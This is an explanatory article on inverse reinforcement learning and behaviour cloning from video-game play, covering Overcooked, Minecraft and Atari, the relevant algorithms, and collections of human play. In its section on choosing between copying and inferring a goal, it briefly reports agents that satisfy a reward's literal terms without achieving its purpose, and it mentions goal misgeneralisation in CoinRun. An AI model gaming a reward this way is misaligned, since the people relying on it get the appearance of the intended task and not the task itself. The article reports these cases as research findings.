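# Inverse reinforcement learning from game play: inferring what players want from what they do

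## What it means to infer a reward from play

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what goal would explain someone's recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is set by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. IRL reverses this process by starting from behaviour and inferring a reward function. In a video game, the behaviour is play, and the recording, or demonstration, is a log of the situations a player met and usually the actions they took.

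### A kitchen as a decision problem

A simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, built by Carroll and colleagues (2019) in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. At every timestep, each cook picks one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, doing nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing.

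The standard description of such a game is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each of which includes everything that affects what can happen next: where the cooks stand, what they carry, how many onions are in the pot and how long the soup has cooked. "Markov" means that the current state is enough to predict the next one without the history, which is why the state has to include the cooking time. The process also has a set of actions and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Carroll and colleagues trained one of their agents by treating a model of the second cook, the human partner, as part of the environment, so the partner's choices affected the transition probabilities.

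The reward function $R$ pays 20 for a served soup and nothing for anything else. Last is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. A player's return is the discounted total:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, a cook would have no reason to pick up an onion, because the onion itself earns nothing. When $\gamma$ is near 1, the reward for the finished soup gives the cook a reason to do every step that leads to it.

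A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ when the player follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return when the player takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Suppose a cook holds a finished soup and needs at least five actions to serve it, the last of which earns 20 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and counting this soup alone, the situation's value under the best policy is $20 \times 0.99^4 \approx 19.2$. A step towards the serving area has the same action value. Standing still for one step has an action value of about 19.0, and a step the wrong way, which the cook must then undo, has one of about 18.8.

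In the ordinary problem the reward is given and the task is to find the best policy. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, sets out the usual route, which runs through the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. A computer can start from arbitrary guesses and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The best policy then takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each situation. This method works for small games whose transitions the programmer knows. In larger games, the agent has to estimate the values, or improve its policy directly, by trial and error.

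### Turning the problem round

The inverse problem has the same situations, actions, transitions and discount, but it starts with demonstrations instead of a known reward function. The task is to find a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are good choices.

Some versions of the kitchen also stock tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so the policy that maximizes the game's score cooks only onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) raises the case of a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. Judged by the score, this player keeps making mistakes. The same moves are sensible under a reward function that assigns more reward to tomato soup, and IRL searches for such a function.

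Searching for a reward that explains the play takes a lot of computation. For each candidate reward, the learner has to solve the ordinary problem of working out what someone pursuing it would do, compare the answer with the recording, then adjust the reward and start again. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, point out that even a single decision process is hard to solve when it has many situations, and inference requires solving it repeatedly. Much of the technical work since 2000 has aimed to reduce this computation.

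### Why infer a reward when the game keeps score

A game's score covers only some of what people do in it. Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, is the usual example. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest with four Minecraft tasks for which they expected a reward to be hard to write by hand. Entrants got a short description in English, a set of human demonstrations and no reward function. In one task, the player starts in a village and must build a new house in the style of the houses around it, without damaging the village. A programmer can easily count blocks, but it is harder to write a rule that recognises "the same style" and to decide how to weigh broken fences against a good-looking house. The organisers explained in their *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human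 Feedback* (2022) that they chose Minecraft because people pursue a wide variety of goals in it, many of which depend on concepts that a program cannot easily detect.

Other goals are specific to one player. Someone may want a computer-controlled opponent that races like a particular friend, or a partner who stays out of the way. The tomato cook has a goal of this kind, and the score measures it incorrectly.

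Researchers can still use the score to check an inferred reward. They hide the score from the learner, infer a reward from play, train an agent on that reward and count the points the agent earns. Few settings outside games and simulations have a true score like this. *BEDD* (2023), a later dataset and benchmark built on the Minecraft tasks, adds a task with a concrete reward, obtaining a diamond shovel, because the tasks without one are hard to evaluate. Checking against the score assumes that the demonstrator was playing for points. A method that correctly inferred what the tomato cook wanted would appear to fail if judged by the onion score.

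### From Russell's question to feature counts

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what it sensed, and a model of its surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. Ng and Russell had two motives, which Rawat and Rust quote: reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how animals and people learn, which would require finding out what the reward is, and an inferred reward could be used to build an agent that behaves well in some domain. Copying the behaviour directly could also serve the second purpose, but Ng and Russell argued that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". In the kitchen, for example,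 a policy must specify what to do for every arrangement of cooks, onions and pots, while the reward fits on one line.

Their central result is an exact test of whether a reward explains a policy. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives it in the following form. Take a game with finitely many situations, write the rewards of all situations as a vector $R$, and call the demonstrated action in each situation $a_1$. The demonstrated policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

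$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of the demonstrated policy in each situation. The first bracket compares where the demonstrated action and the alternative lead. So the condition requires that no single departure from the demonstrated policy takes the player, on average, to a more valuable situation than the demonstrated action does.

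Many rewards pass this test, including a reward of zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that give the widest gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, and they penalised large rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. Both preferences fit into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. They called these choices heuristics, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the selected reward is the demonstrator's actual one. They also gave an algorithm for the more realistic case in which only a finite set of recordings is available, not the whole policy.

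Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward was right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. A feature is a measured property of a situation, such as "a tomato soup is on the serving counter" or "the car is in the right lane". Add up each feature over a stretch of play, discounting as before, and the expected totals are the policy's feature counts, $\mu(\pi)$. The value of a policy is then just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's counts. If a learned policy $\tilde\pi$ comes within $\epsilon$ of them, then for any weights of length at most 1,

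$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon$$

The learner does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds that policy and its feature counts to a collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. Mixing the collected policies, by choosing one at random at the start of each game, then yields feature counts close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also stated that it need not recover the true reward.

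In two experiments, Abbeel and Ng measured their algorithm's performance against a true reward that was hidden from it. One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a positive reward. Every move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Because Abbeel and Ng had generated the rewards themselves, they could plot the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. The algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, while a baseline that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The test favored the algorithm because its features matched exactly the regions on which the reward depended.

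The other experiment was a highway driving simulator. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm learned a policy for each. No true reward existed, so they could not score the results. They picked one policy per style by inspection, judged that it mimicked the style, and reported feature counts and weights. The figures for collisions are the most telling:

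| Style demonstrated | Collisions, human driver | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
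| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The drivers in the last two rows crashed equally often, but one was aiming at other cars and the other merely failed to steer around them. The learned weights reflect this difference. Collisions have a clear positive weight for the first driver and a weight near zero for the second, whose weight for the middle lane is 0.8126. This result is only suggestive, because Abbeel and Ng's theory makes guarantees about the behaviour but not about the weights.

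### Three uses of an inferred reward

How accurate the inferred reward needs to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to reproduce the player's style of play, as in the driving experiment. Any reward works for this if training on it produces the same style, even if the reward is wrong.

A second use of an inferred reward is to do better than the player, or to handle levels the player never saw. The inequality above holds in both directions, so a policy that matches a clumsy cook's feature counts can earn at most $\epsilon$ more than the cook did. To improve on the recording, the learner needs a reward that ranks cleaner play above anything in it. For unfamiliar situations, Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert's turns (behaviour cloning), it can fail at an intersection the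 expert never visited, whereas a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under the country's very high tax on new cars, then used the estimate to predict how they would respond to other tax rates. For these uses, the reward has to be accurate in situations where nobody has watched the player, and an error that made no difference on the recorded levels can change the behaviour on new ones.

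The third use is to help the player. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows an agent in the kitchen with tomatoes that was trained to cooperate with partners who all played for the score. When paired with a person who was making tomato soup, it spoiled the soup. A better assistant would have inferred the person's preference from their first few trips across the kitchen. It would also have had to act differently from the person, such as by fetching a dish while the person carried the tomatoes.

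## Deciding whether to copy the player or infer the goal

Unlike an assistant, a computer player that only has to cook like a friend may not need a reward function, because it can learn to copy the friend's actions directly. This method, called behaviour cloning, is simpler than IRL and usually takes less computation, so it makes sense to ask how well it works before inferring a reward function.

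### Cloning and its compounding errors

Behaviour cloning treats play as a prediction problem. The programmer cuts the recording into pairs, each made up of a situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the player took in it. A neural network receives the situation and outputs a probability for every action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

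This loss is low when the network gives a high probability to what the player did. To play, the program feeds the current situation to the network at every timestep and draws an action from the probabilities. According to *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020), the method needs only the game, a tool to record it and people to play it.

Copying is weak because the network has learned only from situations the player reached. A good cook never gets stuck in a corner, so the recording has no examples of getting out of one. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small mistake takes the clone to a situation outside the demonstrations, where it makes a larger mistake and ends up somewhere even less familiar.

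In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Suppose a game lasts $H$ timesteps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Then the expected scores $J$ of the expert and the clone satisfy, up to a constant factor,

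$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

The clone's chance of leaving the expert's path is at most $\epsilon$ per timestep, or $\epsilon H$ over a game of $H$ timesteps. Once off the path, it can lose at most the $H$ points on offer, so its expected loss is at most $\epsilon H^2$. A clone that errs once in 1,000 timesteps loses at most 10 of the 100 points, on average, in a game of 100 timesteps. In a game of 1,000 timesteps, which lasts 50 seconds at 20 actions per second, the bound rises to all 1,000 points.

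The error rate $\epsilon$ is measured over the situations the expert encounters, and it can be higher than the rate on the training recordings. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that nobody can improve the $H^2$ bound for cloning in general, because in some games the loss does grow that fast. Those are games in which one mistake forfeits all the remaining points. If a mistake loses only $k$ points before the clone returns to situations it knows, the loss is closer to $\epsilon H k$. A wrong step in the kitchen wastes about two timesteps, while a fall into lava in Minecraft can lose the whole game.

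An agent trained on an inferred reward practises in the game, so it makes its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. This only helps if the reward also makes sense in the game states those mistakes lead to.

### A coin in a corridor

In a simple example game, the player starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells and presses left or right to move. The game ends at either wall. In every demonstration, a coin is in the rightmost cell and the player presses right three times. At test, the coin is in the leftmost cell.

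Every action in the clone's training data is "right", so a network that outputs "right" for every input has zero training loss. At test, it walks away from the coin.

Now suppose the learner infers a reward from two features: $\phi_c$, which is 1 when the player stands on the coin, and $\phi_e$, which is 1 in the rightmost cell.

$$R = w_c\,\phi_c + w_e\,\phi_e$$

The two features are always equal in the demonstrations, so how well a reward explains the demonstrations depends only on the sum of its weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward for the coin alone ($w_c = 1$, $w_e = 0$) gives a first step to the left a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at test. A first step to the right, which the agent must then undo, has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so the agent goes left and gets the coin. A reward for the right end alone swaps the two values, and the agent walks to an empty cell, as the clone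 does. A learner that penalises the squared size of the weights would split them evenly. Both directions would then have a value of 0.405, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

Inference does have an advantage here, which shows up if the coin stays on the right and the two buttons swap functions instead:

| Learned from the demonstrations | Coin moves to the left | Buttons swap |
|---|---|---|
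| Cloned policy: press "right" | Misses the coin | Misses the coin |
| Reward for the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin after practice |
| Reward for the right end | Misses the coin | Gets the coin after practice |

A reward based on where the player ends up still applies when the route changes. If the goal moves, inference helps only if the inferred reward depends on the right feature, and demonstrations with the coin always on the right cannot identify that feature. A few recordings with the coin on the left would distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from one for reaching the right-hand end, but a clone trained on them would also learn to use the coin's position. Even an agent trained on the game's true reward can learn to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always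 at the end of the level.

### What scale has done for imitation

Large imitation models have their own version of the corridor problem, called causal confusion. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a driver who brakes for an obstacle. The brake light stays on while the car is braking, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore the obstacle. In games, the previous action can mislead a model in the same way, because players hold keys down for many frames and repeating the last action is usually a correct prediction. An early version of the team's Pixels2Play model, described in *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), predicted recordings well but played badly until the team removed its past actions from the input.

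For the 2026 version, they collected more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games and trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on eight GPUs. They then replaced some frames of a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Except with very little data, larger models and larger datasets produced bigger changes, so the predictions depended more on the screen. The prediction loss also fell steadily, and according to their fitted curve for the largest model, each doubling of the data removes about 15% of the loss above a fixed floor.

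The resulting model plays simple games well, according to the team's own blinded judgement of its best runs. But in one Quake maze, where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, it consistently failed to press them all. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button departs only subtly from the recorded behaviour. The cloning loss counts every keypress equally, whereas a reward for opening the door would depend on pressing all three buttons. Giving the model the text "press the red button" raised its success rate substantially.

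Long levels are still hard for imitation models. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained a small network on about 475 hours of Quake from the same recordings. In 40 two-minute attempts at the first level, it got through the opening areas every time, died in 33 and never finished. Malyshau considers the failures consistent with the network reaching situations that weren't in its training data. The smallest Pixels2Play model and NitroGen, a much larger imitation model, didn't get as far in five attempts each.

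*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of internet video from more than 1,000 games. To test whether this helps with a new game, the paper left one out of the pretraining, then trained the model on 30 hours of recordings from it. The pretrained model completed 52% more combat tasks than an identical network trained from scratch, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game. The model reacts to a single frame and cannot plan ahead or follow instructions.

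Practice with a reward can add a great deal. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, started from two general models that read images and text and trained them to imitate 16.4 hours of play from 172 games. They then let the models practise in 16 small games built for the purpose, each with a programmed score. Success on 300 Minecraft tasks, none of which the models had practised, rose as follows:

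| Model size | Before imitation | After imitation | After practice with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion parameters | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

The larger model gained almost as much from imitation as from practice. Most of the smaller model's gain from practice was in combat, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%, while success in gathering materials rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. NitroGen scored zero on these tasks, but it cannot take instructions, so its score is weak evidence about imitation in general.

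Better demonstrations can also improve imitation a lot. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had programs and an AI model play 518 web games, which yielded 307 hours of recordings with a measure of progress at every step. They trained a model by imitation alone, repeating the examples that came just before progress and removing or reducing those just before failure. Average progress on 50 unseen games rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. Their weighting addresses the problem of the red buttons, but it requires a definition of progress for each game, which a coding agent supplied here.

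Two of the largest projects combine copying with other training and do not measure the effect of copying separately. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) trained a version of the Gemini model mostly on human play, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. The resulting agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports about twice the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks after training on more than 500 billion tokens (small units of data) of play and other material.

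### Copying first, then adding a reward

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) separates what copying contributes from what a reward contributes in Minecraft. The OpenAI team trained a network to copy the players in about 70,000 hours of web videos, using a second network to estimate which keys those players had pressed. In an hour of play, the first network made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the team's paid human players made 5.44.

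They then set a harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, and wrote a reward that paid for each item on the way to it. Training a new network on this reward achieved almost nothing. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacks at random half the time would do that once in $2^{60}$ tries. Starting from the clone, the same reward led the agent as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces. The best results came from first training the clone further on videos of the early game:

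| Item | Agent | Human players given the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

During this training, a penalty kept the agent's policy close to the clone's. Without it, the agent got no further than crafting tables, probably because it forgot skills before it could use them. Copying taught the agent skills that it would never have found through random practice, and the reward trained it to combine them. Since the team designed the reward by hand, the experiment does not test inference. An inferred reward could replace the hand-designed one, but if it were wrong, the agent would use the same skills to pursue the wrong goal.

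### Which to choose

The options differ in what they require:

| | Cloning | Cloning, then a designed reward | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | Essential, though a network can estimate them from video | Same as cloning | Useful, but some methods work from situations alone |
| Access to the game for practice | None | Extensive: 1.3 million ten-minute games for VPT | Extensive, unless the programmer has a model of the game's transitions |
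| Compute | One round of supervised training | Supervised training plus reinforcement learning | Often many rounds of reinforcement learning as the reward changes |
| Source of the reward | None | A programmer | The demonstrations |

The time and hardware needed for cloning vary widely. Malyshau trained the Quake network in 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after an estimated 23 hours of preparing the images. Baker and colleagues used 720 GPUs for about nine days.

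The case for copying is strong. Commercial games rarely let a program practise millions of times, and a clone can learn without playing the game. It also reproduces habits that no one thought to describe: a clone of the tomato cook makes tomato soup without needing a tomato feature. Inference starts from the same recordings, so it can confuse the coin with the right end as easily as a clone can. It also adds a risk, because an agent that trains hard on an inferred reward will find the reward's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of agents that met a reward's literal terms without achieving its purpose. A clone has no reward to exploit, and its compounding errors can often be fixed. Yue and colleagues had people take over whenever their model got stuck, then added these corrections to the training data, of which they made up less than 1%. *Toward the Fundamental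 Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that consulting the expert in this way cannot beat cloning in the worst case, but few games are that worst case.

Copying is therefore enough when the aim is to play like the recorded person, at about that person's level, in situations that the recordings cover well. It works best when games are short or mistakes are easy to undo. If the clone plays sensibly at first but then drifts into situations the recordings don't cover, corrections are the easier fix to try first. Adversarial imitation is another option when the agent can practice in the game. It trains the agent to produce play that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations.

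Inferring a reward is worth the extra work when the controls or levels will change, or when the agent should outperform the player. Dharna and colleagues describe how AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly on reward, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of human play and helped it win the game. A clone of human players would have been unlikely to play that move. An agent that helps someone also usually needs some estimate of their goal, although imitation is used in training assistants that help players build in Minecraft.

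## Recording play and describing it to the learner

Before fitting a reward, a researcher has to decide whose play to record and how to turn each moment of it into numbers. Both decisions limit what the researcher can infer. For example, if the numbers leave out tomatoes, no method can infer from them that a player likes tomatoes.

### Programs and people as demonstrators

The easiest way to get demonstrations is to record another program playing. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trained an agent on the game's true score, recorded eight demonstrations from it and gave the learner only those. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, generated demonstrations the same way, which made it practical to repeat every experiment 16 times. With this method, the researcher knows which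 reward produced the play and can compare the inferred reward with it. Programs can also produce demonstrations in large numbers. *Optimus-2* (2025), for example, provides 25,000 videos of agents carrying out written instructions in Minecraft.

People play less consistently than programs. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) used demonstrations from both people and programs for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. People may pause to think, and during those pauses their most likely action is to do nothing. They also decided when they had finished, and sometimes stopped just short of the highest-scoring position, with the door fully open. Some of their hammering recordings scored so low that they were probably failures.

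These differences changed which settings worked best. The discriminator, the network that distinguishes demonstrations from the agent's play, usually did better on program demonstrations when it received the actions as well as the situations, but including the actions made it do worse on human demonstrations. Two robotics tasks are weak evidence about games, but they are a reason to distrust a method that has only learned from program demonstrations.

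### Frames and actions

An emulated Atari game responds to the same inputs in the same way every time. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, therefore stored only the starting state and the player's inputs, and later replayed the inputs to regenerate the screens. They had to leave out paddle games such as Pong because they could not reproduce the noisy controller exactly. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, saved the messages between each player's copy of Minecraft and the server. They can use these messages to redraw the same play at another resolution or to add measurements they had not originally planned.

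Most play on the internet exists only as video, with no record of the player's actions. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) describes why those actions are hard to recover. A camera can keep turning after the player has let go of the mouse, and a car that steers while pressed against a wall barely moves on screen. Magne and colleagues avoided much of this problem by collecting videos whose makers display their controller in a corner of the picture. In a check on six games, their software read the buttons correctly about 96% of the time. The display lags slightly, though, and because players reassign buttons, the same press can mean different things in two videos.

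They also threw away every stretch in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a model trained on all the data had predicted "do nothing" too often. This left 55% of the original 71,000 hours. This filtering makes sense for cloning, but it could remove evidence about goals, since a player may be idle on purpose, for example while waiting behind a door for an opponent.

A learner can often do without recorded actions if the reward depends only on situations, such as a soup being served. Orsini and colleagues found that demonstrations without actions worked almost as well overall as demonstrations with them. Actions matter more when the situation doesn't show what the player tried to do. For example, a cook who walks into their partner stays on the same tile, so without the actions they look like a cook who chose to wait.

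### Features, internal state or pixels

The learner needs each situation as a list of numbers, and the reward can depend only on what is in the list. For their clones of human cooks, Carroll and colleagues wrote 64 features by hand. These give the relative positions of the nearest onion, dish, soup and pot, the cook's position and direction, and a few similar facts. For agents that could practise in the game, they instead encoded the game's complete internal state as 20 grids the size of the kitchen, each marking one kind of thing. A kitchen of five by four tiles therefore takes 400 numbers.

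Learning from hand-made features takes less data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) explains that cloning from so few human games would have learned very little without them. A single weight on "distance to the nearest pot" also applies in any kitchen. A reward that is a weighted sum over the full grids has a separate weight for an onion on each tile, and learning one of these weights reveals nothing about the others. A neural network can combine the grids into a concept such as "a soup is ready", but it needs more examples.

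The drawback of features is that they can omit what the player cares about. Carroll and colleagues' list of 64 numbers doesn't include tomatoes because their kitchen had none. If a researcher used the same list to study the tomato cook, the learner would have to explain the cook's trips by another feature, such as the cook's position. It might then infer a reward for standing in the corner where the tomatoes are.

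The game's internal state can mislead the learner by including facts that the player didn't know. The MineRL recordings include the player's health, possessions and distance to the objective. If the state also listed a diamond hidden behind a wall, a player who walked past it would seem to the learner not to want diamonds.

A reward that takes in pixels can depend on anything visible, but its input is far larger than in the robotics tasks where earlier IRL methods had worked. After the usual shrinking, an Atari input is a stack of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the 376 numbers that describe a simulated humanoid robot, one of the harder robotics tasks. Few of the pixels matter. In Pong, the score and the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles are enough, but these values have to be exact because a shot that misses its target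 by one pixel earns nothing.

Parts of the image that don't belong to the game can also mislead a model. Magne and colleagues covered the on-screen controller display before training, because the model could have read the player's inputs from it. Their videos also contain chat windows and requests to subscribe, and a learned reward could come to depend on these.

As a compromise, Tucker and colleagues trained an autoencoder on frames from random play. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from it. Standard designs often failed to preserve the ball or the paddle, so the team designed one that assigns each pixel to one of a few types of object. They gave the short list to the reward network, which has to learn from a few demonstrations. The policy can practise for millions of frames, so it still received the screen.

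How much play the learner needs depends heavily on the input and on how much it can practise. Orsini and colleagues used 11 recordings per task, keeping only every 20th step, and Carroll and colleagues' clones learned from fewer than 20 games per kitchen. Clones that work from pixels across many games have used thousands of hours of play.

### Collections of human play

Four collections, all of them several years old, illustrate the range of human recordings available:

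| Collection | Amount | Players | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Grand Challenge (2017) | 45 hours, 5 games | Volunteers in a web browser | Frames, actions, scores |
| MineRL (2019) | Over 500 hours, 6 kinds of Minecraft task | Volunteers on a public server | Frames, actions, internal state |
| Overcooked (2019) | 12 to 17 two-player games in each of 5 kitchens | Paid online workers | Internal state, actions, scores |
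| BASALT (recorded 2022) | 361 hours, 4 Minecraft tasks | 20 paid contractors and a few organisers | Frames, actions |

The Atari players varied widely in skill, with scores from 5 to 3,355 in Space Invaders and from 25 to 41,425 in Q\*bert. Kurin and colleagues trained imitators on all the games and then on only the best-scoring ones. Training on the best 5% of Q\*bert games raised the imitator's average score from 146 to 545, compared with 162 for random play. In Space Invaders and Video Pinball, random play outscored every imitator. An earlier team had reached about 5,130 in Q\*bert with a similar method and a twentieth as many recorded steps, all from games that scored at least 80,700. For imitation, at least, the players' skill seems to have mattered more than the amount of recorded play.

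Filtering by score is a doubtful remedy when the aim is to infer a reward. It requires the true score, which the learner is not supposed to have, and it removes people who were playing for something other than score. Carroll and colleagues dropped games that scored less than roughly what one cook could score alone, which was 220 points in one kitchen. A pair who preferred tomato soup might well have been excluded. When the researchers later paired people with computer partners, many participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. The researchers removed those games too, which was reasonable for a study of cooperation, but these players had a goal that the score cannot show.

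*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids the filter by assuming that an unknown fraction of the recordings is optimal. As the agent improves, the method keeps selecting the demonstrations that best match the agent's current play. Other methods use rankings of the recordings.

Payment also affects what people play for. The MineRL server gave players in-game currency in proportion to the task's reward, so they had a reason to pursue the true score. In the free "survival" mode, it paid them only for time spent, to avoid imposing a goal. Guss and colleagues suggest using that mode to learn the rewards people follow in open play, though it has no true score to check the inferred rewards against.

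The BASALT contractors followed written instructions, and *BEDD* lists where they went wrong. In 67 recordings, the player found a cave as asked but kept exploring instead of ending the game. In several others, the player built a waterfall and stared at it until time ran out, from which a learner could infer that staring at waterfalls is rewarding. One recording has over three minutes of video but only 20 seconds of actions. *BEDD* estimates that such oddities affect under 1% of the recordings. A larger problem is that it counts a recording as a success if the player ended the game, so the 95% success rate includes an apparent misclick after two seconds and excludes the 67 recordings in which the player found a cave and kept exploring.

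The Overcooked collection has only about 18,000 timesteps per kitchen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) added 28 to 31 games for each of four new kitchens, again after removing weak play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows that clones trained on the original games do not cover the range of human play, for example in how two cooks divide the work. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses such a clone, trained on only three to five games per kitchen, as the simulated human in its evaluations.

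*Atari-HEAD* (2019) reduced players' mistakes by having them play 20 Atari games almost frame by frame. With time to think, they made near-optimal decisions. The 117 hours of recordings also include where the players were looking, which could help identify the features they cared about.

Newer collections are much larger. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) uses about 75,000 hours of play from a single team combat game, *Bleeding Edge*. The 8,300 hours that Yue and colleagues recorded are available under an open licence. Several recent collections also describe what the player is trying to do. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) adds written instructions to 5,000 hours from 21 games. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 games in 5,028 hours, some of it taken from older collections. An AI model divided the play into subgoals, and human reviewers checked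 500 of the labelled recordings and approved 95.8% of the time.

These labels could be used to check inferred goals, but they are also inferred from watching play. The reviewers confirmed that a label fitted what was on screen, but nobody asked the players. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the players' own account because it includes recordings of people talking to one another during multiplayer Minecraft, with the speech aligned to the video and the keyboard and mouse input.

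### A model of an imperfect player

Even good players make mistakes, and a learner that assumes perfect play cannot account for them. Suppose a player reaches the same crossing ten times, going left nine times and right once. Such a learner has to infer that the player values both directions equally. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives an example with three observed paths through a maze that has two goals of different worth. No choice of rewards for the goals makes all three paths optimal.

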